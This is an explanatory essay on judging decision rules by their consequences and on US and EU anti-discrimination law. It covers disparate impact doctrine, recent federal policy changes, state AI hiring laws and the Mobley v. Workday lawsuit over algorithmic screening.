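Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors argue for judging decision rules by how they affect people in each setting, because formal standards can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. In one of their examples, a college that follows popular definitions of fairness admits a less diverse and less prepared class than it could have.

Someone who takes this approach has to decide whose interests count. Patty and Penn describe this choice as the main difference between research on algorithmic fairness, which tends to focus on what a rule does for applicants, and research on statistical discrimination, which tends to focus on what it does for the employer.

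Suppose we add borrowers' interests to the lender's payoff. A borrower gains 3 from a loan if she repays and loses 1 if she defaults. Half of the Y applicants with good reports repay, so approving one gives the lender −0.5 on average and the borrower 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or +1. The total is +0.5, which favours approval. If her loss from default is 4, perhaps because it includes her home, the borrower's average is −0.5 and the total is −1, so refusal is better for both her and the lender.

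The payoff is group-blind in both versions, and the decision changes only because the decision maker now counts different interests. Eidelson, who wants to reduce group inequality, similarly warns that looser mortgage lending criteria could make inequality worse if many of the extra borrowers defaulted and lost their homes.

Chicago's traffic cameras show how much evidence is needed to judge a policy by its consequences. Households in majority-Black areas got tickets at a much higher rate, but in 2017 Black Chicagoans were twice as likely as white Chicagoans to die in a traffic accident, as Patty and Penn note. The city would have to know how many deaths the cameras prevent in each area and how much harm the fines do. It would also have to decide how to compare the two.

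Critics can reasonably object that a rule with good overall results may still treat individuals unfairly. A rule that approves a Y applicant with a 50% chance of repaying and refuses an otherwise identical X applicant could improve the overall result, but the X applicant would still want to know why she should bear the loss. Weighing consequences counts her loss but doesn't guarantee her equal treatment, and people who think she has a right to it will want to limit what good overall results can justify.

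### Whether a group-blind payoff is necessary

Sometimes the same mistake does more harm to one group than to another. Suppose a clinic offers a drug to people who may have a disease. Treating someone who has it gains 6 in either group. Treating someone who doesn't have it costs 2 in group X and 4 in group Y, because the side effects are worse for Y. The usual formula gives these cutoffs:

- in X, 2 / (6 + 2) = 25%;
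- in Y, 4 / (6 + 4) = 40%.

At a 30% risk of disease, treatment leaves X patients better off by 0.4 on average and Y patients worse off by 1.0 on average. A clinic that used a 25% cutoff for everyone would harm Y patients to preserve the appearance of equal treatment. Long accepts different cutoffs when the same error harms one group more than the other, but rejects them as a way to equalize false positive rates.

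This clinic's payoff fails Patty and Penn's definition because it depends on group membership even for patients with the same disease and treatment. But their model describes a person only by whether she has the quality in question. If we add the severity of side effects to the description, the clinic may value any two patients with the same disease, treatment and side effects equally. If it does, its payoff is group-blind, and group membership is only evidence about side effects. If a test could predict each patient's side effects, the clinic could stop using group membership.

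So a payoff that depends on group isn't always a sign of unequal concern. Before calling it unfair, one should ask whether group membership is a proxy for a difference in how the decision affects people. In criminal justice, Hedden mentions a proposal by Aziz Huq to use different risk cutoffs for Black and white people when deciding on coercive measures, though only for less serious, non-violent crimes. If detention does more damage in communities where many people are already in jail, a higher cutoff there could reflect equal concern. The court would need evidence of that damage, and it should ask whether the defendant's neighbourhood or family circumstances predict it better than race does.

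Eidelson's argument is harder to redescribe in this way. An employer who wants to break up a racial pattern values hiring a Black applicant partly because she is Black, even if an equally poor white applicant would benefit just as much from the job. If that is a good reason, a group-blind payoff isn't necessary for fairness. This employer may make the same decisions as one who simply prefers Black colleagues, since both would use a lower cutoff for Black applicants. They would differ only if the pattern went away, because the first employer would then have no reason to keep the lower cutoff.

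## Checking what the law requires

An American employer that used a lower cutoff for Black applicants would probably break the law, whether it wanted to end a racial pattern or preferred Black colleagues. An employer that valued everyone equally but used race as accurate evidence about applicants would probably break it too. So a group-blind payoff is not in itself a legal defence, and leaving group membership out of the decision isn't always enough either.

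### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It includes adopting a neutral-looking rule in order to harm a group. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without enough justification, whatever the employer intended.

The Supreme Court recognized the second idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. Congress wrote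 disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

Whether someone can bring such a claim depends on the field:

| Field | Source of law | Disparate impact claims by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, sex, religion, national origin | Title VII | Yes, under the 1991 amendment |
| Jobs: age 40 and over | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, since *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Yes, since *Inclusive Communities* (2015) |
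| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | No, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |
| Government decisions in general | Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution | No, since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) |

The last row matters for courts and police. A defendant who objects to a risk score on constitutional grounds has to show a discriminatory purpose, and unequal error rates alone don't establish one.

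### Blind payoffs, blind rules and equal results

Suppose the reviewer in the running example is hiring, and the credit check is a test of job skills. If she sees each applicant's group, she hires 50 X applicants and nobody from Y, not even the 16 qualified applicants who passed. She has no prejudice and her beliefs are accurate, but refusing those 16 people because of their group is disparate treatment.

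*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) shows that treating groups differently can be illegal even when the statistics behind it are accurate. The department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that this was true but ruled against the department because Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't live as long as the average man. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that really require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

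If the reviewer can't see or infer group membership, she hires everyone who passes, which is 50% of X and 32% of Y. That rule is group-unaware, so a claim of disparate treatment would fail unless she chose the test to keep Y out. A claim of disparate impact could still succeed.

A quota would make the results equal, but it takes group membership into account for every applicant, so it is generally disparate treatment. The 1991 amendment also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on job tests because of race, sex, religion or national origin. This rules out most of the separate cutoffs that error-rate balance would require. It probably also rules out the earlier correction for supervisors' biased ratings, which adjusted each group's scores differently to make them more accurate. If so, the employer would have to fix the ratings instead of the scores.

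Equal results at the end of a selection process do not excuse an unequal step within it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that eliminated Black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates, but it ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court let the candidates who had failed challenge the test.

### A disparate impact claim, step by step

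Title VII sets out three steps for a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel summarizes them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for making such claims much harder to win.

First, the applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Regulators usually start with the four-fifths comparison from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate:

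32% / 50% = 0.64.

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the reviewer hires 50% of X, they would have to hire at least 40% of Y for the ratio to reach 0.8.

A fixed threshold like this can raise false alarms about small groups. With 100 applicants in each group, though, a gap of 18 points or more would arise by chance about once in 100 times, so this gap probably isn't due to chance. The ratio can also hide a large difference when selection rates are high. An employer who accepts 98% of X applicants and 90% of Y applicants has a ratio of 0.92, but refuses Y applicants five times as often.

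Second, if the applicant proves the impact, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer has a good case for the skills test, because 80% of qualified applicants pass it and only 20% of unqualified ones do. The Guidelines would call for a formal study linking test results to important parts of the job. The group-blind payoff helps the employer indirectly, because someone who cares only about finding qualified workers is more likely to have chosen a test that identifies them.

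Third, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose another test costs the same and would produce these results:

| | X hired | X hired and qualified | Y hired | Y hired and qualified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current test | 50 | 40 | 32 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Alternative test | 48 | 38 | 34 | 18 | 0.71 |

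Both tests lead to 82 hires, 56 of them qualified, so the reviewer's payoff is 34 either way. The alternative still falls short of four fifths, but it reduces the impact without lowering her payoff, and refusing it could make her liable. A test that narrowed the gap by selecting fewer qualified people would not be equally effective.

Members of the larger group can also sue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts can't demand extra evidence of disparate treatment from majority-group plaintiffs. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same reasoning applies to disparate impact. That seems right, since the statute refers to race and sex without naming any particular race or sex.

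### The Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Government bodies that classify people by race must pass "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a classification that closely fits it. Title VI applies the same standard to private universities that take federal money.

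The universities failed for several reasons. Courts couldn't measure whether they had achieved goals such as training future leaders. Their racial categories were arbitrary and too broad. Because places are limited, a preference for some applicants counted against others. The programmes also had no end point. Finally, the Court objected to the assumption that people of the same race think alike.

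Those objections apply to both ways a college can use group membership in its decisions. If a college values a diverse class, its payoff depends on race, and it may no longer act on that payoff by preferring applicants of one race. A college that uses race as evidence about an applicant's experience or likely performance has a group-blind payoff, but the objection to racial stereotypes still applies. A college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, if it credits her for something specific to her, such as courage in facing discrimination.

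The ruling was about admissions, and private employers were already subject to Title VII, so it matters for them mainly because judges may read Title VII the same way. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence pointed out that Titles VI and VII use similar language. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and doubts that older decisions allowing some voluntary affirmative action by employers are still sound.

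### Using race to choose among group-unaware models

A company can train many hiring models, none of which uses race as an input, and then use applicants' race to compare the results. If several models are equally accurate, the company may want the one with the smallest racial gap. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it to choose a model for that reason.

The legal argument against switching tests to help a group starts from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the decision broadly, so that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination against the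 group that loses places if it is taken to change the racial balance. On this reading, an employer in the example above who switched tests to help Y would be discriminating against X, which would lose two jobs.

But *Ricci* was about people who had already taken an exam and were counting on the results. The majority said that Title VII lets an employer consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity, regardless of race. An employer that compares models before anyone applies hasn't taken a promotion away from a known person, and it applies the same rule to every later applicant.

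A case about a Virginia high school gives this side some support. The school board replaced the admissions exam with a process that reserved places for strong students from every middle school, and the share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the change, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024, with Justice Alito dissenting. Declining a case sets no precedent, so the question remains open nationally.

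The broad reading of *Ricci* is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact claim. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of discrimination. If adopting that alternative to reduce a racial gap is also discrimination, an employer that notices the gap faces legal risk whether it adopts the alternative or refuses it. The employer's best protection is a reason for the change that is unrelated to racial balance. A company that replaces a noisy test with a more accurate one, or stops training its model on biased ratings, can cite better hiring as its reason even if the gap also narrows.

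### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), on April 23, 2025. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, to review pending cases and old settlements in employment, housing and lending, and to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate impact laws.

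The order overstates the law when it says that this kind of liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. An employer can rebut the claim at the second step. The order's better argument is that the cost and risk of a lawsuit push employers towards racial balancing even when they might win. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* criticizes the order for misunderstanding the law, and notes that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift remedies plaintiffs have already won.

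An order can't repeal a statute, but agencies can change their own rules. The main federal actions since then are:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.
- On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII.
- On June 30 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The law firm Ogletree reports that the agency rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines on July 6.
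- In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory because of their effects alone, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes.
- On July 31 a rule took effect in which OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. NT Lakis, another law firm, expects little practical effect on private employers.
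- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

In July, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual form on which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race, sex and type of job (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argues that it doesn't need the form to enforce the law and that collecting the data may encourage discrimination. Without the form, though, outsiders would find it harder to notice unequal results.

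The four-fifths comparison may be dropped next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. In the meantime, the record-keeping duties under the Uniform Guidelines continue. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the government renewed its approval of these duties on June 24, and the approval runs until June 2029. The renewal came two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional.

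### What the June 2026 opinion says and whom it binds

The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it can make employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination and would change each step of a claim. Applicants would need strong evidence that a specific practice caused the gap. Employers would need to show only that the practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. An alternative practice would have to work just as well and cost no more, and the employer would win if either point were open to reasonable debate.

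Under this reading, the reviewer's skills test would be safe unless the applicant could prove that the alternative test was as good. The bigger change is for requirements with a weak connection to the job. The opinion treats aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, yet those are the two kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel explains *Griggs* by saying that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that there was no such intent.

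The opinion has support in recent decisions. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The argument is weakest on business necessity. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it said it was restoring the meaning that business necessity had in *Griggs* and later cases, before *Wards Cove* (1989) made the defence easier. A standard that requires only that a practice be convenient or helpful is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

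The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it. CBS News expects it to make complaints to the EEOC harder to win. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private lawsuits. The EEOC's rules also have limited force, because Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, on the ground that the Constitution treats age differently from race.

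Employers who stop checking their selection rates can still lose a private suit, but if they check the rates and change a test in response, they may face a claim of disparate treatment. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about whether to keep testing for disparate impact.

### State and city laws

State disparate impact claims also survive the opinion, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Some states have strengthened their laws while the federal government retreats. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets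 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from defending a discrimination claim by saying they relied on AI.

New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit and publish selection ratios by race and sex. In the running example, the published ratio for Y would be 0.64. The city doesn't require any particular ratio, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the test. However, an applicant's lawyer could use the published ratio to start a claim. Mills puts the maximum penalty for breaking the audit law at $1,500 per violation per day.

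The executive order calls for finding ways to override state laws, which could eventually affect these rules. Until a court or Congress acts, a company that hires across the country has to follow the rules of the strictest state in which it operates, whatever the EEOC enforces.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday tests whether a vendor of hiring software can be liable as well as the employers who use it. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. Mobley therefore doesn't need to show that anyone at Workday meant to harm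 his group, or that the software used race or age as an input.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, treated the ruling as a warning to employers, but the judge decided only that the claims could proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminates.

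The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue Workday as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two November 10 filings. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, saying the classes could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Mills.

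Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions. The plaintiffs challenge three features that compare CVs with job postings, measure how well applications fit, or find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software.

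This argument about causation is serious because the same software could have a large impact at one employer and none at the next. In the running example, a score that led to equal treatment at one cutoff excluded all of Y at another. But if a feature the vendor chose ranks older applicants lower for every customer, those applicants have a common complaint about the ranking, even though employers use it differently. Data on scores by age and employer would help settle which description is more accurate.

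The June 2026 opinion doesn't directly affect the case, because these are private claims and the opinion excludes age. Workday could still use the opinion's reasoning to defend against the race and sex claims, and the judge could reject it.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. Other directives apply much the same test to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, mainly at work.

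The EU has no four-fifths rule, so a court would decide whether 50% against 32% was a particular disadvantage. If it was, the employer would have to justify the test. Finding competent staff is a legitimate aim, and the test is appropriate because it predicts who is qualified. It is harder to show that the test is necessary if the alternative test is available, which finds just as many qualified people and excludes fewer Y applicants. The employer would have to prove necessity, whereas in the United States the applicant has to prove that a suitable alternative exists.

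Under EU law, as under *Manhart*, accurate statistics do not excuse direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of actuarial data. From December 2012, insurers could no longer use sex to set prices for new customers. They could still use neutral evidence such as a driver's record, even if men and women then paid different amounts on average.

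An institution needs to know people's groups to check for indirect discrimination, but EU privacy law generally prohibits processing data on race, religion, health and some other sensitive characteristics. Sex and age are not on that list, so discrimination by sex or age is easier to check. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act addresses this conflict by letting providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

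The original permission in Article 10(5) covers only providers of high-risk systems. A bank that buys a scoring tool is a deployer, so it couldn't rely on that permission to audit its own loans by ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category, as part of the package that led to the Act's amendment in 2026. A bank that wants to use the wider permission should check the conditions in the amended text, since EU lawmakers debated how strict the necessity test should be.

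Under either version, permission to use sensitive data for an audit does not extend to decisions about individuals. A lender could use ethnicity data to discover that a credit check is less accurate for Y, then look for a better check. But raising Y's cutoff because Y applicants repay less often would be direct discrimination, however carefully the lender had handled the data.
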